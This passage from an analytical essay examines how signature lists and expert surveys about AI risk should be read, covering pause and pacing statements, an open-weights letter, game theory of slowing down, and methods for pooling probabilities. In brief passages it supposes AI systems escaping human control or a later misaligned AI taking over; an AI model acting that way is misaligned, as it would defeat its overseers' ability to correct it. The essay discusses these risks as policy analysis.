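People can also mean different things by "safe". Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, signed the statement. In *Anthropic delenda est*, she says that anyone who tries to build superintelligence without scientific consensus on safety and the public's consent is evil, and that Anthropic does extra harm by making the project look safe. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, is not among the roughly 90 signers the website names. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she criticises Anthropic for nearly the opposite reason, saying it has focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm that today's chatbots can do. Elmore and Khlaaf could agree that Anthropic is not a safe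 AI company, but they would want it to become safer in different ways.

### When a coalition shares a belief

The Future of Life Institute's announcement shows how easily people can read too much into a coalition. It opens with the claim that "experts agree" that the pursuit of self-improving AI will rapidly create systems we cannot control, then presents the statement as a response to this danger and lists Pinker first among the signers. But the statement Pinker signed attributes that warning only to Anthropic. The announcement also quotes a call to "curb Anthropic's political influence", which isn't in the published statement and may come from an earlier draft.

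A more cautious approach is to assume that a coalition agrees only on what its least committed signer accepted. Dan Hendrycks claimed roughly that much agreement for the MisAnthropic Statement. According to Constantin, he said that the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything" but are all wary of a company that has decided the world is better off with it in charge. That shared belief is about trust and power, and Pinker's name makes it more credible because nobody can dismiss him as a loyal member of the AI safety movement. But because he could sign without believing that self-improving AI will escape human control, his name makes the list weaker evidence for that claim.

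AI researchers may not hold even the shared belief. The people named on the website include a former prime minister of Nepal, two novelists and several pure mathematicians. They may judge a company's honesty as well as anyone, but their views add little to an estimate of what AI experts think about the technology.

Hadfield and Danny Sawyer, who doubts that pacing will work well, are among the least committed signers of the pacing statement. They and Gao all say in their own words that they want the option of slowing down to exist. This is good evidence of a shared belief, because they were free to describe something else. If their explanations had contradicted one another about what they were endorsing, they would have agreed mostly on the wording.

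Bruce Schneier wished he hadn't signed the extinction statement once he noticed the word "extinction", so that text contains a definite claim that people can reject. Signers of the company statement might have similar regrets if the phrase "not a safe AI company" were spelled out. Pinker would presumably have refused to sign if the company statement had said that Anthropic's work could kill everyone, and Soares would presumably have refused if it had said that Anthropic exaggerates the danger to win favourable laws.

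Agreement is also more convincing when the signers would support the same next step. Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, wants Anthropic to stop pursuing self-improving AI immediately and to push for binding laws that would make its competitors stop too. Verdon's movement wants faster AI development. Both men could sign a call to "reject" Anthropic's ambitions because the statement doesn't specify what that would involve. A bill containing Aguirre's proposals would probably divide the coalition.

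## Do researchers who see the same risk want different policies?

Researchers who see the same risk often want different policies. In December 2024 Geoffrey Hinton told BBC Radio 4 that there was a "10% to 20%" chance of AI causing human extinction within three decades, according to NDTV. In September 2025 Dario Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). A month later Hinton signed the superintelligence statement, which demanded a prohibition. Amodei was invited to sign but did not.

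Amodei was less keen on a prohibition than Hinton, though his figure was at least as high. That doesn't necessarily mean they want different policies for the same risk, because their figures measure different things. Hinton's covers extinction by a certain date. Amodei's has no date and covers things going "really, really badly", which could include disasters that leave nearly everyone alive, so he may think extinction is less likely than Hinton does.

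The two men may also fear different disasters. On Anthropic's website in July 2026, Amodei wrote that his primary concern is an authoritarian government building more powerful AI than the United States and using it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. His second concern was misuse by attackers and "serious alignment problems."

Suppose two people both put the chance of disaster at 20 percent. One thinks nearly all of that risk comes from AI escaping human control, and the other thinks half of it comes from a dictatorship winning the AI race. The first might expect a ban that only democracies obeyed to reduce the risk, while the second might expect it to increase the risk.

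### Stopping alone and stopping together

Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic and signed both the extinction and pacing statements. His March 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, written in a personal capacity, examines the steps between risk and policy. He separates what one developer can do alone from what several can do together. A company that is ahead can "burn a lead", using its head start for safety work until its rivals catch up. It can also drop out of the race and fall behind. Neither requires anyone else's consent, but the lead may be short, and the companies still racing remain dangerous. Stopping together avoids this problem, but somebody has to negotiate and enforce the agreement.

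Demis Hassabis has supported only the second kind of stop, one that others join. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause on that condition, to give regulation and society time to catch up, and he replied, "I think so." Accounts of her question differ on who would have to join. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* says every company and country, while the wording quoted in a New Savanna blog post, *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), mentions only the other big AI companies around the world. The second condition is weaker because a government could still run its own project. Under either condition, his answer doesn't commit Google DeepMind to stopping first.

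Hassabis and Amodei discussed this on stage the same week. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis thought a slightly slower pace might be good but would need coordination. Amodei, who expected AGI in one or two years, said he wished it were five to ten years away, as Hassabis expected. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes, pointed out that he could just slow down. Amodei replied that adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it would be very hard to reach an enforceable agreement with them. If the United States stopped selling chips to China, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out".

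Later, either Hassabis or Amodei said that having more time would be "better for the world". The machine-made transcript attributes the remark to Hassabis, while Transformer attributes it to Amodei. Both had already said they would prefer more time, so the attribution hardly matters.

Transformer calls the executives' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer that everyone slow down. Carlsmith thinks it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country rushes to superintelligence and gets there first, 60 percent if a rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes.

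Whether this is a stag hunt depends on how bad it would be to survive under the rival. The table combines Carlsmith's probabilities with invented values. Extinction is worth 0, and a surviving world led by your country is worth 1. If neither side rushes, the surviving world is worth the average of one led by your country and one led by the rival. If both rush, each is equally likely to win the race.

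| Your country | Rival | Expected value if a rival-led world is worth 0.5 | Expected value if a rival-led world is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes slowly | Goes slowly | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Rushes | Goes slowly | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Goes slowly | Rushes | 0.20 | 0 |
| Rushes | Rushes | 0.35 | 0.25 |

If a rival-led world is worth 0.5, your country should go slowly when the rival does and rush when the rival rushes, as in a stag hunt. If a rival-led world is worth nothing, your country should rush whatever the rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The change happens at a value of about 0.11. Two people who agree on every probability of extinction can therefore still disagree about whether their country should keep to an unenforced slowdown.

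Amodei fears permanent authoritarian rule, which presumably puts him nearer the last column. Even there, both sides prefer a joint slowdown (0.45) to a race (0.25), so someone with his views has good reason to want an enforceable agreement and to refuse to stop alone. This is consistent with what he said at Davos and with the pacing statement he signed in July. In June, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism.

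Carlsmith adds that a government that doesn't believe in the risk may rush regardless and may not want an agreement. He also points out that in a stag hunt, assuming the rival will cheat can make it true, because each side then rushes in self-defence. Jeff Klingner of Google made the optimistic version of this point when he signed *Pacing the Frontier*. He thinks coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the companies see that the others also want to slow down.

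### Could anyone check that rivals had stopped?

Carlsmith worries that countries could secretly violate an agreement or refuse to join it. He sees computing power as the most promising thing to control, because frontier AI needs a great many chips from a very specific supply chain. Research on better algorithms is much harder to monitor.

People who agree on controlling access to chips can still want different policies. David Krueger, the AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Canadian parliamentarians in testimony on openparliament.ca that developers are wrong to believe stopping is impossible. He argued that the race couldn't continue at anything like its current pace if nobody could get huge numbers of chips and the energy to run them. Krueger would use chip controls to stop everyone, while Amodei wants to keep chips from China, which would leave American companies free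 to continue.

Agreement within one country looks easier. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation because governments already make companies do things they wouldn't otherwise do. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thinks American companies could coordinate easily, and that an arms race with China is a much larger threat. Stephanie Chan of Google warns that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, makes such coordination harder.

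Proposals also differ on who should act first. The pacing statement is addressed to the US government, but in a September 2026 letter, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws called on AI companies to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately and to work together until progress on safety had clearly overtaken progress on capabilities (New York State Assembly, 2026).

Experts agree more when a question leaves out competitors. *Coordinated Pausing* cites an earlier survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent thought AGI companies should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The quoted question doesn't mention competitors, so someone could agree with it and still share Amodei's objection to stopping alone.

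### What a delay would buy, and what it would cost

A delay in AI development is useful only if people use the time well. Carlsmith wants researchers to spend it learning to make AI safe, with help from AI systems, so he favours rules that allow such research and set standards for resuming development. People who think alignment is hopeless with anything like current methods may prefer to shut down almost all AI research and development. They could share his estimate of the risk and still oppose his version of a slowdown.

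Delay also postpones the benefits of safe superintelligence, which might cure diseases and protect people from other catastrophes. In a 2026 analysis summarised by Carlsmith, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today and concludes that a slowdown of a few years at most is usually worthwhile. This holds even if the initial risk of death from superintelligence is 99 percent, because the value of waiting depends on how quickly it lowers the risk.

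Carlsmith gives future generations more weight and is more favourable to delay. About 0.75 percent of the world's people die each year (60 million of 8 billion), and he assumes a 0.1 percent annual risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both the deaths and this risk, he calculates that another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this reduction would be quite easy to achieve for the first few years, though perhaps not for decades.

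P(doom) doesn't include how much a delay would lower the risk. Of two researchers who both put the risk at 20 percent, one may think a year's delay would lower it to 17 percent, and the other may think it would lower it only to 19.95 percent. On Carlsmith's figures, the first should support the delay and the second should oppose it. James Koppel relied on the level of risk alone when he took a 1 percent chance of extinction as reason enough not to build a system. Carlsmith criticises advocates who do this without considering how fast safety research is progressing.

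Amodei has a personal reason to take the harm of delay seriously. Fortune (2025) reports that his father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50 to about 95 percent within three or four years. Amodei says this taught him the urgency of solving such problems. His father's death makes it easier to believe that Amodei weighs the benefits sincerely, though it doesn't strengthen the case for speed.

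Some researchers think a slowdown could increase the risk. A comment on Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* quotes Rohin Shah, a safety researcher now at Google, who worried that algorithms and computing power would keep improving during the delay, making it easier for a later misaligned AI to take over. He also expected restrictions to fall hardest on the most safety-conscious developers. Shah signed the pacing statement in 2026, but he could have done so without dropping either objection, since the statement calls only for the tools.

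A slowdown might also put too much power in a few hands. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines thinks many pause proposals would do this, and he signed because he wants time to design a better mechanism. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI, who also signed, fears that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced work into private systems that outsiders can't inspect. Dean Ball had similar worries about a global ban. All three care about the design of the institution at least as much as the probability of disaster.

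### The open-weights letter

Four days before the pacing statement came out, a group of companies and organisations published a letter against restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The letter followed the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei wrote that some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

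Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives the full text of the letter. The signatories argue that open weights widen access to AI, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They admit that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but think that attackers will have advanced AI anyway and that defenders need comparably capable models. They add that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They want more computing power for startups and researchers, and no "premature restrictions" on open models.

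The original version of Nvidia's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, had 25 signatories, including Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), and more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August. The table compares five companies' positions on the letter and the pacing statement.

| Company | Open-weights letter | Pacing statement |
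|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed after publication | Endorsed by the company |
| Google | Signed after publication | Signed by employees |
| Meta | Original signatory | Signed by employees |
| SpaceX | Signed after publication | Conspicuously absent |
| Anthropic | Not a signatory | Endorsed by the company |

On 27 July, Amodei explained Anthropic's absence from the letter. He said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and agreed with much of the letter, including its points about access and customer control. But he didn't accept that open models necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years. He called for chip controls, action against companies that copy American models' abilities on an industrial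 scale by training on their outputs, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

OpenAI's two endorsements don't contradict each other as written, because a government could leave most open models alone and still limit the largest automated research projects. In its endorsement of the pacing statement, which Mowshowitz reprints, OpenAI says it hopes to work with "the open-source community" on the tools.

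Slowing AI development and allowing open models could conflict once open models are good enough to automate AI research. If a company releases such a model, no later agreement can recall it, and anyone with enough chips can use it to continue AI research. Governments would have to restrict the release of these models, control the chips or accept that some developers won't slow down. By calling restrictions "premature", OpenAI leaves itself room to support them later, but it hasn't had to say when they would be appropriate.

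Mandatory testing might resolve part of the conflict. Ten days before the open-weights letter, Hassabis proposed a US-led body that would test frontier models up to 30 days before release, as Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports. Companies would take part voluntarily at first. Later, both open and closed models would have to pass before release in the United States. This is close to what Amodei wants. Google signed the letter and Anthropic didn't, so comparing only the signatures would exaggerate how far apart the two chief executives are.

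### The split at Meta

Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, signed the pacing statement and warned in his comment that society might not be ready for the rate of progress. He thought frontier AI companies were very close to AI that beats the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. According to The Next Web, Mark Zuckerberg told the New York Times on the day the statement came out that rival companies' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values".

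Zuckerberg expanded on this in August in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He couldn't understand why people who expect AI to eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance would rush to build it. He also objected to the idea that the only safe path is "an extreme concentration of power". In an interview reported in Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he argued for putting the technology in everybody's hands, though he also wants humanity to keep control of superintelligence.

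Zuckerberg may disagree with his rivals partly because he has a low p(doom), but his main argument is about who would hold power. Drago also fears concentrated power but hopes for a well-designed pacing mechanism, whereas Zuckerberg would rather rely on distributing AI widely. His argument is weaker against the pacing statement than against a plan to give one company or government control, because the statement's signers don't specify who would control the tools.

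His position also suits Meta. Investors and the industry mostly see the company as chasing OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the technology newsletter Sources, and it was about to release the weights of a new coding model. A year earlier, Zuckerberg had written that Meta needed to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence (reported in Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). The two positions are compatible, but his emphasis had shifted in a way that helped the company.

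### Do policies or interests come first?

Perhaps people choose a policy for commercial or political reasons and then find a risk estimate to match. Several positions on open weights fit this explanation. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs its chips. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and tighter rules on open ones could protect it from cheap competitors. Krueger lists the "desire to make tons of money" among developers' reasons for racing.

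OpenAI's behaviour is good evidence that a company can change what it signs without changing its view of the risk. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described both companies as critical of open models. OpenAI signed the open-weights letter within days, in the same week that it disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The breach gave it little reason to worry less about losing control of models. Political pressure, or reluctance to stand apart from the rest of the industry, seems a more likely explanation for its signing.

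Financial interest doesn't predict the signatures well either. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* describes the three large companies missing from the original letter as those with the most to gain from a crackdown, but two of them then signed. Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese open-weight models even though he acknowledged that it would protect American companies from competition. That counts in his favour, but less so because the chip controls he prefers would also hold back Chinese competitors.

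The commercial explanation is weaker for individuals. Zhao and Zuckerberg both have a stake in Meta's success, and Leo Gao and Ball both work at OpenAI, but each pair disagrees about how urgently AI development needs to slow down. Hinton has had no AI company to protect since leaving Google, but his support for a prohibition could still come partly from his politics. Likewise, someone who distrusts international institutions may find arguments that the risk is high less convincing because of the policies those arguments seem to require.

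Carlsmith suggests that people who oppose a slowdown because they think the risk is tiny ask what policy they would want if they changed their minds about the risk, and what it would take to change them. Supporters of a prohibition could ask how low the risk would have to be before they dropped the demand. People who would want the same policy whatever their p(doom) must have another reason for wanting it.

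Amodei has come close to naming a condition of his own. He said that he and Hassabis could work out the competition between them if the United States stopped selling chips to its adversaries. If those sales stopped and Anthropic kept racing at the same speed, the commercial explanation would become much more convincing.

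## How should signatures and surveys be combined into a picture of expert opinion?

A patient reader can piece together Dario Amodei's views from his interviews, essays and company's stock market filing, but nobody can do that for all 1,134 people who signed the pacing statement on its first day, or for the thousands of researchers who signed nothing. The evidence about a whole profession's views consists mostly of signature lists and survey averages, which people often misread because they mix up three quantities.

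The number of experts who hold a view, such as that AI has at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, is a different quantity from the probability that the group assigns to a catastrophe. That probability depends on the method used to combine the members' estimates. A third quantity is the probability that the available evidence supports, which may differ from what anyone in the group believes.

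Suppose 60 experts out of 100 put the risk at 4 percent and the other 40 put it at 30 percent. Then 40 percent of the group thinks the risk is at least 10 percent, the average estimate is 14.4 percent, and the median is 4 percent. All three figures accurately describe the group's opinions, but if everyone relies on the same flawed argument, the evidence may support a number far from all three.

A letter directly shows only the minimum number of experts who hold a view. It contains no probabilities, so it can't show how likely the group thinks the danger is. Surveys are therefore the better source for the spread of opinion, while signatures show who will endorse a text in public. Both are indirect evidence about the danger itself, since widespread worry among people who know a subject is some reason to worry too. The strength of that reason depends on whether those people reached their views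 independently.

### When agreement adds evidence

When two experts report the same probability, the right combined estimate depends on where they started and whether they relied on the same evidence. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay on combining forecasts, both experts start at 50 percent, and each finds evidence that favours "no" by three to one, which lowers their estimate to 25 percent. If they found it independently, the two pieces together favour "no" by nine to one, and the combined estimate should be 10 percent. If they both read the same study, it should still be 25 percent. If both had started at 10 percent and independently moved up to 25, it should be 50 percent.

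The numbers alone are not enough to determine which of these cases applies. In *Combining Overlapping Information*, Clemen (1987) studied this problem for a decision maker who believes that experts' opinions are dependent because the experts share information.

The people who signed the pacing statement had much of the same information. Almost half of them work at Anthropic, where they can see the same internal results and have the same chief executive, who also signed. Many will have read the same books and posts, and all of them could have read about the Hugging Face breach in the days before they signed. If the organisers first invited their own contacts and signers then forwarded the page to friends, the list also partly reflects who knows whom.

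Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones. When *n* people's judgments have an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as precise as the mean of this many independent judgments:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The table applies the formula to the extinction statement at its launch, when roughly 350 people had signed it, and to the pacing statement on its first day and on 2 August.

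| Average correlation (ρ) | 350 signers | 1,134 signers | 1,324 signers | Any number of signers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350 | 1,134 | 1,324 | No limit |
| 0.01 | 78 | 92 | 93 | Under 100 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 20 | 20 | Under 20 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Under 5 |

The effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ, so extra names soon add little information. At a correlation of 0.05, a list of 350 people is nearly as informative as one of 1,134, and the 190 people who signed the pacing statement after the first-day copy was made add about a twentieth of one independent judgment.

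These correlations are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. They are presumably well below 1. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and see the same data often disagree sharply about timelines and risk.

The formula also describes an average of numerical judgments that are all equally correlated, and a list of signatures isn't such an average. Two colleagues at Anthropic probably think more alike than one of them and a stranger at Meta. If a correlation of 0.05 applied only within each company, the 1,134 signers would count as about 57 independent judgments instead of 20, which is a reason to value a list drawn from many places. Adjusting the effective sample size also doesn't correct for the list including only people who agree.

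Dependence matters much less when counting supporters, because 1,134 people signed regardless of how much they influenced one another. A politician can ignore ρ when estimating how many employees would support a policy, but not when using the signatures to judge whether the danger is real.

### Three ways to combine the same forecasts

Surveys collect probabilities, which letters do not, but someone still has to choose an opinion pooling rule, a way to combine several people's probabilities into one. If three experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.01, 5 and 50 percent, the mean is 18.3 percent and the median (the middle answer) is 5 percent.

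The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of about 1.7 percent. An expert's odds are the probability that the catastrophe happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so the three experts' odds are roughly 0.0001, 0.0526 and 1. The cube root of their product is about 0.0174, which converts back to the 1.7 percent probability. The arithmetic mean of the same three forecasts is more than ten times as high.

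The table shows how each rule reacts when one of the experts changes.

| Three forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, 5%, 50% | 18.3% | 5% | 1.7% |
| 0.0001%, 5%, 50% (a firmer sceptic) | 18.3% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 0.01%, 5%, 90% (a more worried pessimist) | 31.7% | 5% | 3.5% |
| 5%, 5%, 50% (a moderate replaces the sceptic) | 20.0% | 5% | 12.3% |

The mean depends mostly on the pessimist and the geometric mean mostly on the sceptic. The median ignores how extreme either of them is.

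The best argument for the mean is that it suits someone who thinks one of the experts is right but has no idea which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* adds that probabilities are the correct scale for decisions, and that one unreliable source has a limited effect on the mean, whereas a single absurdly low forecast can pull the geometric mean almost to zero. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024) describes a mathematical argument for averaging, a theorem that only weighted averages meet two conditions. If everyone gives an event the same probability, the group must give it that probability too, and the group's probability for an event must depend only on the members' probabilities for that event.

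The geometric rule can break the first condition when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose two researchers both put the chance of avoiding catastrophe at 90 percent. One splits the remaining 10 points into 8 for loss of control and 2 for misuse, and the other does the reverse. Pooling the three outcomes geometrically lowers the total risk of catastrophe to 8.2 percent, although both researchers said 10. A survey's overall risk estimate would then depend on how many kinds of catastrophe the questionnaire listed.

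Still, there is a good case for the geometric rule. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on combining expert forecasts, recommends it because it gives real weight to very low probabilities. A sceptic who says one in a million may know something that a sceptic who says one in ten thousand doesn't, but their forecasts affect the mean almost equally. The thesis also reports that the rule typically does better than the mean on real data. It cites *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014), which used forecasts from more than 1,300 experts. Questions about extinction are very different from the ones in such tests, though, and nobody can check the answers.

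Another argument for the geometric rule is that it gives the same result whether people update on news before or after pooling their estimates. Suppose two experts put the risk of catastrophe at 5 and 50 percent, and then learn something that doubles the odds. They get 38 percent if they update and then average, but 43 percent if they average and then update. The geometric rule gives 31 percent in either order.

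Elkin and Pettigrew aren't sure this consistency is desirable. In their example, Daniel and Fang are equally good judges of horses. Daniel thinks it very likely that a horse called Sugar won yesterday, Fang thinks it very unlikely, and both are about to learn the result. If Sugar did win, Daniel's opinion should arguably count for more afterward, and a mean that follows Bayes' rule gives him more weight automatically. If he had said 80 percent and Fang 20, a win would change their weights from 50:50 to 80:20.

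The median is useful when a few answers may be nonsense. A reply to *Average probabilities, not log odds* imagines ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten, so the mean is about one in 100, which is far too high. In another reply's example, ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus with a particular genetic sequence. Nine guess tiny odds, but the tenth has looked up the sequence and found it in every variant of the Covid-19 virus, so the median would ignore the only person who knew the answer.

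The right pooling rule also depends on which mistakes matter most. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes a proof by Neyman and Roughgarden that every scoring system rewarding honest forecasts has its own matching pooling rule. The mean matches a penalty based on squared error, while the geometric rule matches a logarithmic penalty, which grows without limit as the probability a forecaster gave to something that happened approaches zero.

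The choice makes a large difference with real forecasts too. In the AI Impacts survey, the mean answer about extinction was more than three times the median. The median among safety leaders is five times the median among AI researchers. In the adversarial collaboration, the two camps' final forecasts were 20 and 0.12 percent. Weighting the camps equally, the mean is 10 percent, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7 percent.

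Elkin and Pettigrew conclude that no single rule suits every occasion. They also discuss keeping a range instead of a single number. In the first example, the range would run from 0.01 to 50 percent, which is too wide to guide many decisions but less misleading than "experts say 5 percent". Researchers should publish the full spread of survey answers so that readers can apply whichever rule fits their purpose.

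### Majorities for the premises, a minority for the policy

Combining yes-or-no opinions creates a different problem, which the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call the discursive dilemma. Suppose three experts agree that governments should slow AI development if and only if AI may soon escape human control and governments could enforce a slowdown.

| Expert | AI may soon escape control | Governments could enforce a slowdown | Governments should slow AI |
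|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each expert is consistent, the majority view is not, because two of the three experts accept each premise and two reject the policy that follows from them. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that neither majority voting nor any other rule that treats all people and all propositions alike can turn every set of consistent individual judgments into a consistent set for the group.

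If a letter contains both premises and the policy, only Ana signs it. A reader who sees one name out of three may wrongly conclude that most experts aren't worried about losing control. Surveys can just as easily lead to the opposite mistake. If one poll finds that most experts fear losing control, and another finds that most think governments could enforce a slowdown, a campaigner may wrongly claim that experts want a slowdown.

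The problem doesn't arise with large majorities, because if more than 75 percent of a group accept each of two premises, more than half must accept both. In the expert survey cited in *Coordinated Pausing*, 93 percent supported pausing over dangerous capabilities and 98 percent supported testing for them, so at least 91 percent must have supported both. When AI researchers are more evenly divided, only surveying the same people on all the premises and the policy can show whether a majority accepts the whole argument.

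### Who counts as an expert?

The extinction statement's organisers decided who had sufficient standing to sign, while the pacing statement's organisers accepted anyone who worked for an eligible employer. Surveys have covered researchers who published conference papers, safety researchers and forecasters. Each group knows something that the others mostly don't.

| Group | What its members tend to know well | What may skew their answers |
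|---|---|---|
| Machine learning authors | How AI systems work and where they fail | Many have given little thought to catastrophes |
| AI safety researchers | The arguments and experiments about losing control | People who think the risk is tiny seldom choose this work |
| Forecasters | How often similar events happen, and how to express uncertainty in numbers | Most have less technical knowledge |
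| Staff of frontier AI companies | Unreleased models and internal plans | Pay, shares, loyalty and shared information |

Company staff are the hardest group to assess. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (Fortune, 2026). Few outsiders could have said this with such authority. Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, claimed that at AI developers, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

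If Marks is right, senior people may be more worried because they see more. Or the people who joined early and have since been promoted may have joined because they were already worried. A survey could help separate these explanations by asking staff their rank, when they joined and how worried they were then.

Nobody is an expert on every part of a typical statement. An engineer who trains models may have excellent evidence about how soon AI will automate research, but no special knowledge of whether the United States and China could verify an agreement. Arms control specialists would be better judges of that, but hardly any of them could sign the pacing statement. It therefore makes sense to choose experts separately for each claim, and to report each group's views separately before combining them.

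Organisers should state how they define an expert. Caviola and Saad (2025) did this well in *Futures with Digital Minds*, a survey about whether computers could have subjective experiences. They list their 67 participants as 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 people in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people with no specific expertise. They call everyone an expert "for simplicity", admit that few specialise in the topic, and warn that the sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. Readers who disagree with this definition can therefore judge how much to discount the results.

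### Should better forecasters count for more?

Giving more weight to people who have been right before seems sensible because it favours knowledge over fame. It could also settle whether a safety researcher or a sceptical professor deserves more attention without judging their credentials.

A relevant track record is hard to find. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, point out that weighted averaging, unlike simple averaging, needs data on past performance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. (Language models drafted most of that text, and RAND's researchers then checked and revised it.) Forecasts about AGI will resolve eventually, but a forecast about human extinction can resolve only if extinction happens, and then nobody would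 be left to score it.

Short track records also mostly reflect luck. If 100 people answered ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about one of them would get at least nine right. A good record on one subject may not carry over to another. Superforecasters, for example, underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did.

Track records are already useful for weighting forecasts of what AI will be able to do in the next year or two, because there are enough results to compare. For the probability of catastrophe, weighting experts equally is easier to defend. Organisers could publish a result weighted by track record alongside the equally weighted one, as long as they fix the weights before seeing the answers. Otherwise they could try several definitions of a good record and keep the one that gives the result they wanted.

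### Designing a better expert statement

Organisers could avoid most of these problems by running a survey alongside the letter. The pacing statement is a convenient example. They would begin by splitting its text into separate claims:

1. There is a real risk that AI capabilities accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems.
2. Leading companies could be close to automating AI research.
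3. Competition makes it very hard for a company or country to slow down alone.
4. The US government should support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development.

For each claim, respondents would agree, disagree or say they don't know. When someone disagrees, it helps to know whether the dispute is about facts, the theory that connects them, or values. A fifth item could cover whether governments should use the tools within two years, since Leo Gao and Dean Ball might well answer it differently even though both signed.

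Next, the organisers would define who is eligible before they invite anyone, for instance everybody who held a technical job at one of five named companies on a particular date. They would then ask everyone in that group. If the group is too large, a random sample of 1,000 would do nearly as well, provided the organisers keep following up with people who don't reply.

The response rate matters so much because it limits how far the people who didn't respond could shift the result. Suppose 70 percent of respondents agree with a claim. If 60 percent of those eligible responded, then between 42 and 82 percent of the whole group agree, whatever the others think. If 90 percent responded, the range is 63 to 73 percent. Andrew Trask's signing rate for the pacing statement's first evening was about 4 percent, which leaves a range of about 4 to 100 percent.

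To keep survey answers anonymous, each person should get a single-use link, and an outside body should hold the names so that no employer can see who said what. Results for very small teams should stay unpublished for the same reason. People who want to answer under their own names could still do so.

After the separate claims, the survey would show respondents the complete statement and ask whether they would sign it publicly and whether they would sign it anonymously. Those who wouldn't sign could choose from a list of reasons, such as a false premise, a demand that is too weak or too strong, distrust of the organisers, lack of expertise or fear of trouble at work. The gap between the public and anonymous answers would roughly measure how much support stays hidden. The answers would also help to supply the signing rates needed for a Bayesian reading of a signature.

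The survey should ask for probabilities in a separate section, ideally before respondents see the statement, so that they don't adjust their numbers to fit their decision about signing. Each question needs a defined outcome and a date. Respondents should also estimate the risk with and without a coordinated slowdown, because people who agree on the overall risk may disagree about how much a slowdown would reduce it. The organisers could randomly split the group in half, give each half a different wording, and ask everyone what had most influenced their view. If most people named the same essay or incident, their views might not be independent.

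A survey like this takes longer than a letter, and companies may refuse to supply staff lists. It would also attract less attention than a page of famous names, and it can't replace the public commitment of signing. Organisers who want publicity will still publish letters, but they could run the survey the following month.

### The Chicago panels

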